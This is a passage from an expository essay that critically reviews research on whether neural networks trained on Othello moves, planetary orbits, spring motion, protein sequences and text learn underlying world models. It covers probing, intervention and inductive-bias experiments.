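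But the transformer only tends to "merge" boards with the same legal moves. If it treated them as identical, the score for those pairs would be close to 0, not 0.458. States with the same legal tokens also tend to be similar in other ways. For example, positions 2, 3 and 4 have the same legal tokens and are on average 1.3 steps apart, while pairs of positions with different legal tokens are on average 2.3 steps apart. A network that gave similar labels to nearby positions would therefore show a gap in the same direction even if it ignored which tokens were legal.

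### Do the findings conflict?

The decoding experiments and the inductive-bias probe can both be right. Probes and edits concern how the network chooses moves, while the inductive-bias probe tests which features it relies on when it learns from 100 examples. The activations contain the board along with much else, such as the latest move and traces of the order of play, and fine-tuning can pick up any of it. (The experiments also used different networks, with eight layers in one case and twelve in the other.)

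Coin-toss labels are also an unusual thing to learn. Even a network that encodes every tile separately would have to learn an arbitrary label for each combination of 64 tiles, and knowing the board wouldn't help it predict a label it hasn't been shown. A learner who understood Othello perfectly might guess 0 for every board whose label it hasn't seen, which would lower its D-IB.

Vafa and colleagues also tried tasks that depend on the board in more natural ways, and here training on moves helped the transformer a lot:

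| New task | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more black or white discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

They nevertheless conclude that networks with better inductive-bias scores do better on these tasks, based on correlations between accuracy and the ratio of R-IB to 1 − D-IB. They report the correlations without their signs. When recalculated from the published scores, the correlations are almost the same size but negative (about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96), which means that networks with better ratios did worse on the new tasks. One untrained network with an extremely high ratio strongly affects these results, but the correlations among the five trained networks alone are still between −0.6 and −0.7. For Othello, the inductive-bias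 scores are therefore poor evidence about whether a network can use its knowledge of the board.

The result on the five-position line is harder to explain away. With 100 examples, every position almost certainly appears with its label, so a learner that tracked the position would score close to 1 on both measures. The transformer made no errors in predicting legal tokens, but it scored 0.483 and 0.677. It did not treat two routes to the same position as equivalent when it learned something new.

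### What the moves already determine

Even a perfect result in Othello would not settle the main question about physical causes. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the moves, together with the fixed rules, determine a unique board at each step. The robot's position likewise follows from the initial grid and the instructions, but even a complete log at the weather station leaves the air pressure uncertain.

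The Othello board is both a cause of later moves and a summary of earlier ones, and the experiments can't separate these roles. Kenneth Li makes a similar point in The Gradient, where he calls the board a "sufficient statistic" of the moves for predicting the next one. It is impressive that the network learned which summary to compute without being given the board, but the text determined everything it had to infer.

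The taxi routes come closer to having a hidden physical cause. No single route contains the street map, and closing a street would change the routes drivers take. A model has to piece the map together from many journeys, and the 2024 model did this badly.

Li illustrates the Othello experiment with a story about a crow outside a window that hears two friends call out their moves and tracks the game with seeds on the windowsill. When one of the friends rearranges the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Rearranging the seeds corresponds to editing the network's activations. If the friend secretly flipped a disc on the real board instead, the later moves would follow from the altered board, but the seeds would still show the old one, at least until somebody called a move that the seeds ruled out.

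## Does a model that predicts physical data represent the physics?

The moves of an Othello game determine the board, but a record of a planet's past positions does not include the mass of its star or the pull of gravity. A model that needs these quantities has to infer them from the motion. Researchers have looked for such quantities in networks trained on planetary orbits, oscillating springs and protein sequences. Using probes, they often find physically meaningful quantities, but which ones they find depends heavily on how they presented the data. There is much less evidence that the networks have learned a general law.

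### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues applied their inductive-bias probe, which fine-tunes a network on small new tasks, to a transformer trained on orbits. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and recorded the planets' coordinates every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so each position became a pair of tokens. They then trained the transformer, which had 109 million parameters, on 20 billion of these tokens to predict the next one.

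The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead, than that of a forecast that each planet stays where it is. This comparison is needed because a distant planet hardly moves in a week, so even that forecast could have a high R².

Newton's law gives the force between a star and a planet as

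F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to output the size of this force. They then ran a symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its answers:

| Sample | Best formula for the transformer's forces, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
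| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three of them don't involve distance at all. For comparison, the researchers built an "oracle" that received the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated each force from the two most similar cases where the force was known. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's estimates in all five samples.

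Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But they drew all five samples at random from the same test set, so the transformer had no difference between them to respond to. Instead, probably no short formula fits its answers, and the search returned a different ill-fitting one each time.

The comparison with the oracle is also somewhat unfair. A planet's own mass, m₂, has almost no effect on its orbit, just as heavy and light balls fall at the same rate, so the transformer could learn almost nothing about m₂ from its input. Yet the force is proportional to m₂, which varied between planets by a factor of up to 10,000. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including the correct force at two moments of every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Someone who knew the law could work out the rest, because a force of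 4 units at one distance must be 1 unit at twice that distance. But the transformer would have had to learn a separate constant for each of 1,000 orbits during fine-tuning, while the oracle had the masses from the start.

Two other tests largely avoid this problem, and transformers failed both. In one, the transformer had to predict the force on each planet in our solar system relative to the largest force on that planet, so the planet's mass cancels out. In the other, the researchers trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The formula that best fit its predicted forces was m₁/exp(r), which does fall with distance but is still wrong. The finding that the transformer didn't generalize by Newton's law is therefore better supported than the claim about five different laws.

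A model can fail such a test and still contain some trace of the law. Vafa and colleagues also gave three large language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the ten values were forces. The models mostly filled in the missing forces badly. All three can state Newton's law when asked, but to use it here they would have had to recognize that it applied.

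### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argue that the original transformer failed because of how it received the data. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who proved the theorem about concepts in text.) Each of the 7,000 bins starts with its own random vector, so the initial vectors don't encode that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe could recover a bin's coordinate from its vector with an R² of only about 0.86. When Liu and colleagues used the probe to plot a circular orbit, the circle broke up into four fuzzy clouds.

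Gravity depends on distance, so Liu and colleagues consider a poor map of space a "deal breaker" for learning gravity. In experiments with sine waves, they found that using fewer bins made the map much better. Their fitted formula implies that with twice as many bins, it takes about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

The poor map is probably only part of the explanation. The probe used the bins' vectors from before any layer had processed them, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store a better map nonlinearly. A network that predicts positions well 100 steps ahead must compute somewhere how the bins relate to each other.

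Liu and colleagues then replaced the bins with continuous coordinates, so the network no longer had to learn the map. But when the network extended an orbit from its own predictions, small errors built up and often sent the planet into the sun or off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training mostly fixed this. With the best settings for each, continuous networks then predicted better than binned ones for every amount of data tested.

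The last change was to the context length, the number of past positions that the network can use:

| Context length | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The ellipse parameters are the lengths of the orbit's two axes and a vector that gives its orientation and elongation. Johannes Kepler discovered in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, decades before Newton explained why. Liu and colleagues therefore call the network with the long context Keplerian and the one with the short context Newtonian. At intermediate lengths, the networks gradually became more Keplerian as the context grew.

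The Keplerian network also made more accurate predictions than the network that encoded the force more precisely. This counts against the idea that better prediction leads a network towards the causes of its data. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, which is plausible. A network with two positions has to estimate the planet's velocity from the difference between them. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the level that worked best in their tests, would shift a straight-line forecast by about 0.22 in each coordinate. On an orbit of radius 1, gravity moves the planet only 0.04 away from a straight path in one step. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions can average out most of the noise.

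### What decoding a force adds

The high score for force with two positions may be less informative than it looks. Write **r**(t) for the planet's position at time t, **v** for its velocity, **a** for its acceleration and Δt for the time between observations. (The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass.) Over a short interval,

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ **r**(t) + **v**Δt + ½**a**Δt²

**r**(t − Δt) ≈ **r**(t) − **v**Δt + ½**a**Δt².

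Adding these equations removes the velocity:

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + **a**Δt².

The two positions on the right are the network's inputs, and the position on the left is its output. Rearranging gives

**a** ≈ [**r**(t + Δt) − 2**r**(t) + **r**(t − Δt)]/Δt².

So the acceleration is nearly a weighted sum of the two inputs and the output, which a linear probe can compute. If a network predicts the next position accurately and some layer holds both that prediction and the two inputs, the probe will recover the acceleration from that layer, however the network made the prediction.

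Δt is 0.2 in the data that Liu and colleagues used, so the weights are 25, −50 and 25. For example, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 can move from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) and then to (0.980, 0.199). The weighted sum of these positions gives an acceleration of 0.997 towards the sun, and the correct value is 1.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the formula only works when the planet moves a short way between observations. On the smallest and most elongated orbits in the data, the acceleration at the closest approach to the sun is 100, but the formula gives only about 19. R² depends most on such extreme values, so a probe that relied on the formula alone would probably score below 0.999. The long-context network predicts better but has a lower score for force, so accurate prediction isn't enough to make the force readable. The network must also keep the previous position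 in a readable form, which is less necessary when it can use 99 others.

The probe could score highly even if the network didn't use force. The sun has the same mass in every orbit that Liu and colleagues simulated, so the acceleration is a fixed function of the planet's current position, −**r**/|**r**|³. If a layer computes many nonlinear functions of the position, a linear probe may be able to recover the acceleration as a weighted sum of them. Running the probe on an untrained network would show how much of the score comes from this. A more direct test of whether the network uses the acceleration would be to change its encoded value and check whether the predicted position shifts by the change times Δt².

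The fixed mass is also why two positions are enough. In the data from Vafa and colleagues, the star's mass varied by a factor of ten between solar systems. A heavier star bends the planet's path more, so the same two positions could lead to different third positions. A network would need at least three past positions to estimate how strongly a new star pulls.

Liu and colleagues also only decoded variables, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested how a network learns new tasks. The Othello experiments showed that these two methods can give different results. A network that encodes force almost perfectly along some direction should need only a few labelled examples to learn to output it, so the Newtonian network might well pass the force test. But Liu and colleagues didn't fine-tune that network on new tasks, so their reply doesn't show that it would generalize by Newton's law.

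### Is force the right thing to look for?

The abstract of the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* describes its aim as learning "the veridical world model", by which it means Newton's. The paper compares the Keplerian network to someone fitting complex curves to past data. But for one planet and one star, Kepler's ellipse is an exact solution. Once the star's mass M is known, the planet's position and velocity at any moment determine the ellipse and the planet's place on it, and these determine the position and velocity in turn. For example, the length A of half the long axis follows from the planet's speed v and distance r:

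v²/2 − GM/r = −GM/(2A).

The left side is the planet's energy per unit of mass, which stays constant throughout the orbit. So a network that encodes the axis has encoded the energy in another form.

Physicists also have exact formulations of mechanics that don't start from force. Hamiltonian mechanics derives all motion from a formula for the total energy. In Lagrangian mechanics, an object moving between two points follows a path for which a quantity called the action doesn't change under small variations of the path. Both predict the same orbits as Newton's law. It would be strange to conclude that a network had the physics wrong because it encoded energy and momentum but no forces.

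Ziming Liu, first author of *From Kepler to Newton*, seems to agree. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the paper, he writes that "world models are not unique" and allows that people in a parallel universe with the same physical laws might have developed a fundamentally different theory. Many models may perform equally well on a single task such as predicting orbits, so he suggests training on more varied systems. Newton's laws still apply to chaotic motion, for instance, but extending an ellipse doesn't help predict it.

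The interventionist account of causes gives a reason to prefer Newton to Kepler. Suppose an asteroid hits a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 and raises its speed by 10%. The planet moves onto an ellipse with a semi-major axis of 1.27, but the law that relates force to distance stays the same. A network that uses that law needs only two positions from after the collision to predict the new orbit. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one until all 100 came from after the collision. Testing networks on orbits with sudden kicks would therefore be a good way to distinguish these two kinds of network. But a network that used Hamiltonian mechanics would recover as quickly as one that used Newton's law. Interventions can show whether a network has learned the rule that produces orbits or only the shape of the orbit, but they don't show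 that force describes the rule better than energy does.

There is a further complication about what caused the training data. According to the appendix of the paper by Vafa and colleagues, their program picked the size and elongation of each orbit at random and then solved Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on a known ellipse at a given time. That calculation doesn't use the force at all. Setting the elongation to a different value would change the sequence of positions, so the elongation is a cause of these data in the interventionist sense. A network that encoded the ellipse would match the data-generating process more closely than one that encoded gravity. (For real planets, gravity is certainly a cause, and Liu and colleagues did generate their orbits step by step from the gravitational acceleration.)

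### A mass on a spring

The worry that a probe might find a quantity the network doesn't use is easier to check in a simpler system. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers to predict the motion of a mass on a frictionless spring. Each sequence gave the position x and velocity v at regular intervals. If the spring oscillates with frequency ω, the exact values after a time Δt are

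x′ = x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt)

v′ = v cos(ωΔt) − ωx sin(ωΔt).

A transformer could work out the four coefficients that multiply x and v from earlier steps and then apply them to the latest values. This is the matrix exponential method. It could also use one of two approximations. A linear multistep method combines the positions, velocities and accelerations at several past moments. A Taylor expansion starts from the latest values and adds corrections based on how quickly they are changing, how quickly that rate is changing, and so on. Each method needs its own intermediate quantity, so Kantamneni and colleagues looked for all three:

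| | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best R² when reading the quantity from the activations | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Largest share of variance in the activations that the quantity explains | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of transformers that still beat guessing when the quantity replaces the activations | 44% | 44% | 72% |

For the last row, the researchers rebuilt a layer's activations from the intermediate quantity alone, put them back into the network and ran the remaining layers. The exact coefficients gave errors about ten times smaller than the other two quantities did. When the researchers rebuilt the activations with a different time step or frequency, the forecasts changed to match. This is much better evidence than decoding alone that the network uses the intermediate quantity. However, "guessing" here means always predicting the dataset's average, which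 is easy to beat.

All three quantities were fairly easy to decode, even though the transformers probably used only one. To see why, Kantamneni and colleagues constructed artificial activations from only the exact coefficients. Probes for the other two quantities scored about as well on these as on the real activations. A probe here could therefore decode a plausible physical quantity with an R² of 0.67 just because it was correlated with the one the transformers probably used. Correlation could also explain why probes decoded force with an R² of about 0.9 from a network that tracks ellipses.

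The transformers' method suits the data because the time step could be as long as a full oscillation, and the approximations fail over a step that long. Suppose the mass starts at rest at x = 1, with ω = 1, and the next observation comes a quarter of an oscillation later. By then the mass has reached x = 0 with a velocity of −1. If the initial force had stayed constant for the whole step, the mass would be at −0.23 with a velocity of −1.57. The exact coefficients give the correct result directly, without tracking how the force changes during the step. With shorter time steps, the approximations would also have been accurate, and the transformers might have learned something closer to force.

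The result may not extend far beyond frictionless springs. For springs with friction, the exact coefficients explained at most 16% of the variance in the activations, and none of the three methods stood out. The transformers were also very small, and the data had no noise.

### Do protein models know how proteins fold?

Natural protein sequences come from evolution rather than from a program someone wrote. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and forces between its atoms usually fold it into a particular shape. Two amino acids far apart along the chain may touch in the folded protein, which biologists call a contact. If a mutation changes one of them, the protein may keep working only if the other changes too. Over many generations, positions in contact therefore tend to change together, or co-evolve. Biologists can predict contacts by lining up the sequences of related proteins and finding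 pairs of positions that vary together.

A protein language model learns from sequences alone, often by filling in hidden amino acids. Yet its activations contain a lot of information about which amino acids are close together in the folded protein. The model might have learned something about the physics of folding, or it might have stored patterns of co-evolution from the millions of sequences in its training data.

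Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, investigated this in ESM-2. They changed each amino acid in a sequence to each of the 20 kinds in turn and recorded how the model's scores changed at every other position. They counted pairs of positions that strongly affected each other as predicted contacts. The method trains no probe, so the predictions must come from ESM-2 itself. Across 1,431 proteins, an average of 80% of the strongest predictions between positions far apart in the sequence were real contacts, compared with 67% for a standard co-evolution method. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports similar results on 50 of the same proteins.

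Cells sometimes make a shortened version of a protein. One version of myoglobin, for example, is missing two of the spiral segments called helices. ESMFold, which predicts shapes from ESM-2's activations, put the rest of the chain almost exactly where it sits in the full protein, with a typical deviation of 0.81 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. That shape would expose a patch of water-repelling amino acids that the missing helices normally cover, so the real fragment is unlikely to keep it. Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of error in many of the 18 shortened proteins they examined.

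Removing part of the chain is an intervention on the protein, and it barely changed ESMFold's prediction. This is good evidence that ESMFold has not learned how proteins fold, although the researchers judged the predicted shapes by their exposed patches and did not measure real fragments. AlphaFold2, which receives an alignment of related proteins, made the same error, so the error isn't unique to language models.

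Zhang and colleagues tested what ESM-2 relies on by hiding all of a protein sequence except two segments of 11 amino acids that touch in the folded protein, then revealing more of the sequence step by step. Revealing amino acids next to the segments restored the predicted contacts about three times as effectively as revealing the same number at random. About 16 extra amino acids on each side were enough to restore the contacts for half of the pairs whose segments were closest together along the chain.

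This result doesn't rule out physics, because neighbors in the chain also strongly affect a segment's physical shape. The suddenness of the change is more telling. In a protein called SusD, ESM-2 predicted none of the contact between two helices when 13 neighbors on each side were visible, but all of it when 14 were. Most of the segment pairs that recovered showed a similar jump when a single amino acid was added. It's hard to see why one more amino acid would so often change the physics that much, but it could easily complete a pattern stored in the model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 stores many small patterns, each linking a pair of short segments, and that it can use the same pattern for different protein families.

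The contacts it encodes can still be real. If a protein had folded differently, natural selection would have favored different pairs of amino acids, so contacts are among the physical causes of the sequences. A latent can match these contacts even if the model hasn't learned how a new sequence folds. A protein model that captures the effects of evolution also may not capture the history that produced them. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* argues that modelling which amino acids are likely at each position is different from working out how sequences descended from common ancestors.

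### Renaming the amino acids

A more recent experiment suggests that protein models do not work like the standard co-evolution methods. In *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, Batra and Keluskar (2026) consistently swapped the letters that stand for amino acids, such as writing every L as K and every K as D. Positions that varied together before the swap still do, so a method that uses only this covariation must predict the same contacts. They proved this for two standard methods. But when they shuffled all 20 letters at random, ESM-2 kept only 1.5% of its original predictions on average across nine proteins. When they swapped letters only between chemically similar amino acids, it kept 65.5%.

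The difference depends on which letters are substituted, not just how many. In one protein, Batra and Keluskar changed the same 76 of 104 positions in different ways. ESM-2 kept about 70% of its predictions when the new letters stood for amino acids chemically similar to the originals, and about 1% when the new letters were random. Larger versions of ESM-2 performed better with similar swaps but no better with random ones.

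Batra and Keluskar conclude that high accuracy doesn't prove that a model predicts contacts through co-evolution. They are right if "through co-evolution" means calculating the covariation afresh from the input sequences. But a model that had stored co-evolution patterns for particular amino acids, as Zhang and colleagues propose, would also fail the test, because the altered sequences would no longer match the stored patterns. A model that represented the physics of folding perfectly would fail too. Exchanging L (leucine, which repels water) and K (lysine, which carries an electric charge) throughout a protein describes a different molecule, which would probably not fold in the same way. The experiment therefore rules out one kind of calculation but can't distinguish stored patterns from physics.

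### Proteins without relatives

Proteins unlike any in the training data are a better test, since the same physics applies to them but stored patterns may not. Zhang and colleagues point out that ESM-2 performs better on a protein when its training data contains more sequences similar to that protein's, which we wouldn't expect if it had learned how folding works. Batra and Keluskar cite a finding from *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (2026) that the precision of contact predictions falls by 30 to 36 percentage points when the test avoids overlap with the training data.

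Seçkin, Colinet and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating transformer-based models for structural characterization of orphan proteins*, studied parasitic worm proteins that have no detectable relatives outside the worms' genus. ESMFold, OmegaFold and AlphaFold2 all gave low confidence scores to the shapes they predicted, and their predictions tended to differ where confidence was low. Their predictions of local structure, such as which parts of the chain form helices, matched much more closely. Nobody has measured the true shapes of these proteins, so the study can't show directly that the predictions are wrong. Some of the proteins may also have no fixed shape, although Seçkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully explain the results.

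Some evidence suggests that protein models can go beyond known families. Garcia, Dixit and Rocklin (2026), in *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success*, collected 614 proteins that researchers had designed from scratch and tested in the laboratory. ESMFold distinguished the successful designs from the failures moderately well, even though designed proteins have no evolutionary history of their own. Subramanian and Thomson (2025), in *Rapid discovery of new-to-nature protein domains by novelty-first forcing of language models*, report that protein language models can generate folds absent from a standard catalogue of natural ones, though these are still only candidates.

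Both findings are evidence that the models do more than match each sequence to a family in their training data. They are weaker evidence against the models having stored pairs of touching segments, because a model could combine familiar pairs into an unfamiliar protein. To test whether a model has stored such pairs or represents how proteins fold, researchers would need proteins whose touching segments are unlike any pair in the training data, along with laboratory measurements of how those proteins fold.

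## Do text-trained models map the world or the statistics of text?

Nobody can calculate the correct beliefs about what produces ordinary text. But researchers know the true values of some things people write about, such as the location of Los Angeles and the year Cleopatra died, and probes can read many of these values from a language model's activations. Counting which words appear near each other can produce a similar map of places and dates, which makes the probes' success less surprising but doesn't make the map inaccurate.

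### Places and dates inside Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from the Llama-2 language models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and works of art through the models, and saved the activations at the last token of each. They trained linear probes on these activations to estimate the latitude and longitude of each place, or the date of each death, release or publication.

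Besides R², they measured the proximity error. For each place, this is the share of all the probe's estimates that land closer to the place's true position than the estimate for the place itself. Guessing would give 50%. The results for the largest model were:

| What the probe estimates | Number of names | R² | Proximity error | Proximity error for regions or periods left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
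| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.91 | 7.1% | 16.4% |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.86 | 12.1% | 18.8% |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 | 26.2% | 43.3% |
| Deaths of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.84 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Releases of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.89 | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Publication of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.75 | 18.2% | 20.0% |

Probes were more accurate on larger models, and nonlinear probes barely improved on linear ones. Asking the model for a place's coordinates made little difference to the probe's accuracy, but putting ten random tokens before the name reduced it.

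For the last column, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country, state or borough, and then tested them on places there. They did this because a model might encode only which country each place is in. A probe could then learn one latitude and longitude for each country and put every place in the middle of its country. This would produce a fairly good world map, but the geography would come from the probe's labels.

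The probes did worse but still beat guessing, by only a little in New York. They tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They accept that a set of regions that cross national borders could produce the same result. Leaving out a century or decade did little harm, perhaps because most missing periods lie between two that the probe was trained on.

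*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reused two of these datasets with a different kind of probe and also found continuous structures for time and US geography in the 7-billion-parameter model, so the finding doesn't depend on one probing method. This isn't an independent replication, though, because the model and the names were the same.

### Does the model use its map?

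Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that tracked location or date, and changed a few of them in the smallest model. They prompted the model with the title and creator of a famous song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19", and fixed one "time neuron" at a range of values. This changed the decade the model predicted for all three works. They ran the same test on nine random neurons for comparison.

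The evidence for space is weaker. Gurnee and Tegmark set one "space neuron" to zero, and in a sentence describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, the model's probability for "Europe" fell to about a seventh of what it had been. But they listed only the ten contexts where the model's predictions worsened most, so the typical effect could be much smaller. They didn't test whether changing a city's encoded coordinates makes the model name different neighbors. They describe representations of space and time as only an ingredient of a causal world model.

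Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, did try to move objects, though not on a map of the world. They gave a small Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", averaged its activations for each spatial relation, and reduced these averages to three dimensions. In that space, "above" and "below" pointed in nearly opposite directions, and adding the vectors for "above" and "right" gave nearly the vector for "above and right". Such sums were off by an average of 6° in the reduced space and 67° in the full activations, where 90° would mean no relation. The geometry therefore describes only a small part of what the model encodes about these phrases.

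Next, Tehenan and colleagues added one of the directions to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The model gave the intended answer in 74.3% of 600 trials, including every trial for "above", "below" and "left" but only 5% of those for "behind". A direction that only made the word "above" more likely would also pass this test. The result would be more convincing if moving the cup above the table in this way also led the model to answer that the table was below the cup. The prompt also states the layout, so the task is closer to tracking an Othello board than to learning where cities are.

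### How word counts make a map

Towns near each other tend to appear in the same news stories, timetables and local histories. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan reported that simple statistical methods could roughly recover the relative positions of cities from text. According to Gurnee and Tegmark, early studies like this one covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

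Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out why this is possible. They assume that how often two places appear together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between them. Let P_i be the frequency of town i in text, and P_ij the probability that towns i and j appear in the same short stretch. They measure the association between two towns as

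M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / [½(P_ij + P_iP_j)].

This is zero when two towns appear together exactly as often as chance predicts. Imagine five towns spaced evenly along a coast road, at positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Suppose M is 1 for a town paired with itself and halves with every step along the road. Neighboring towns then appear together 67% more often than chance, and the towns at opposite ends 6% more often. These counts turn into coordinates as follows:

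1. A word-embedding model, a simple relative of a language model, learns one fixed vector for each word. Training makes the inner product of two words' vectors approximate M, so neighboring towns get similar vectors.
2. Subtract the average of the five vectors and find the direction along which they differ most. It runs from one end of the road to the other, and the towns' values along it are proportional to −1.28, −1, 0, 1 and 1.28.
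3. Train a linear probe on that one number. Its best estimates of the towns' positions are −1.73, −1.35, 0, 1.35 and 1.73, which explain 96% of the variance in the true positions.
4. Include another direction, along which the values are proportional to 0.78, −1, 0, 1 and −0.78. Adding 1.35 times the first set of values to −0.35 times this one gives the true positions exactly.

The text need not mention the road, a distance or a direction. Because M depends only on distance, the map could equally be reversed, so the probe needs labelled examples to learn which end is north. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's suspicion that their probes memorized a conversion between two coordinate systems.

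In general, the directions correspond to waves along the road. If M falls off exponentially over a typical distance σ, a wave of frequency k has an amplitude proportional to √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)). The lowest-frequency waves are therefore the largest, and a probe can estimate positions fairly well from a few of them. The months of the year repeat, so their lowest-frequency waves are a sine and a cosine, which together arrange the months in a circle.

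Karkada and colleagues found the predicted curves for months and years both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a large language model. They also calculated patterns for the 48 contiguous US states using only the distances between the states' centers. The main patterns in the word embeddings and the language model looked similar to the calculated ones, although the theory is only approximate for unevenly spaced places.

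### Does this explain the map away?

Even if the model has learned only the statistics of text, those statistics depend partly on where places are. If a city had stood on the other side of the continent, people would have mentioned it alongside different rivers, roads and towns. Its location is therefore a cause of the text in the interventionist sense, and the co-occurrence account describes how that location affects the model's activations.

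A further experiment by Karkada and colleagues supports this reading. They removed every count of two months appearing together from their Wikipedia data. Word embeddings trained on the remaining counts still arranged the months in a circle, in the right order. The information came from other words, such as "ski", which appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach", which does the opposite. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

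To explain this, they suppose that the time of year, t, affects how often writers use each word:

P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − t_i)],

where t_i is the time of year when word i is most common and g is a function that peaks at zero. If two words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(t_i − t_j)],

where K depends only on how far apart the two words' seasons are. The assumption about distance now follows from a shared hidden variable. In a large vocabulary, thousands of words carry traces of that variable, so deleting the counts for twelve of them barely matters. A model that captures these patterns has found something more general than a list of word pairs.

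The sceptic is right, however, that a map a probe can decode doesn't show that the model has inferred anything about roads, coastlines or travel, because a method that only counts pairs of words can produce one. Those counts also reflect more than distance. Washington and Moscow, for example, are far apart but appear together in many news stories. If a model's map came only from such counts, political ties should make some distant capitals appear too close together. Checking the probes' errors for this pattern would help show how much the latent reflects location and how much it reflects which places people write about together.

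A map in a model's activations also doesn't show that the mapped place exists. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Louwerse and Nick Benesh whose title states that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. The word counts in that book were shaped by Tolkien's idea of mountains and rivers that don't physically exist.

It's also unclear how much of the map in a large language model comes from simple counts. The theory applies to fixed word vectors, while a transformer adjusts its activations to the context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, for example, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer. And the theory doesn't predict whether later layers use the map, for instance to work out which of two cities is further north.

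### Colors without eyes

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues reported a similar finding for color. In language models trained only on text, the distances between representations of color words closely matched how different the colors look to people. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), the resemblance grew as the models got larger. Huh and colleagues found roughly the same layout when they counted which colors occur near each other in photographs.

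The layout matches human perception better than the physics of light. Red and violet are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, but they look fairly similar to us, which is why we can draw a color wheel. A latent shaped like that wheel corresponds to something about human eyes and brains. The photographs aren't fully independent evidence that the layout exists outside us, because camera makers design sensors and color formats to suit human vision.

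### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues argue that such cases are part of a general trend in which neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They name the idea after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real objects on a wall. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and networks trained on either would come to represent the reality that produces them.

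Their mathematical argument concerns an idealized world:

1. The world is a sequence of events. A camera turns each event z into an image x, and a writer turns it into a text y. Different events always give different images and different texts.
2. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. With ideal training, the inner product of its representations of x_a and x_b equals log[P(x_a, x_b)/(P(x_a)P(x_b))] plus a constant.
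3. Each image corresponds to exactly one event, so two images occur together exactly as often as the two events behind them. The logarithm is therefore the same for the images as for the events.
4. The same reasoning applies to texts. A network trained on images and a network trained on texts will therefore judge the same pairs of events to be similar.

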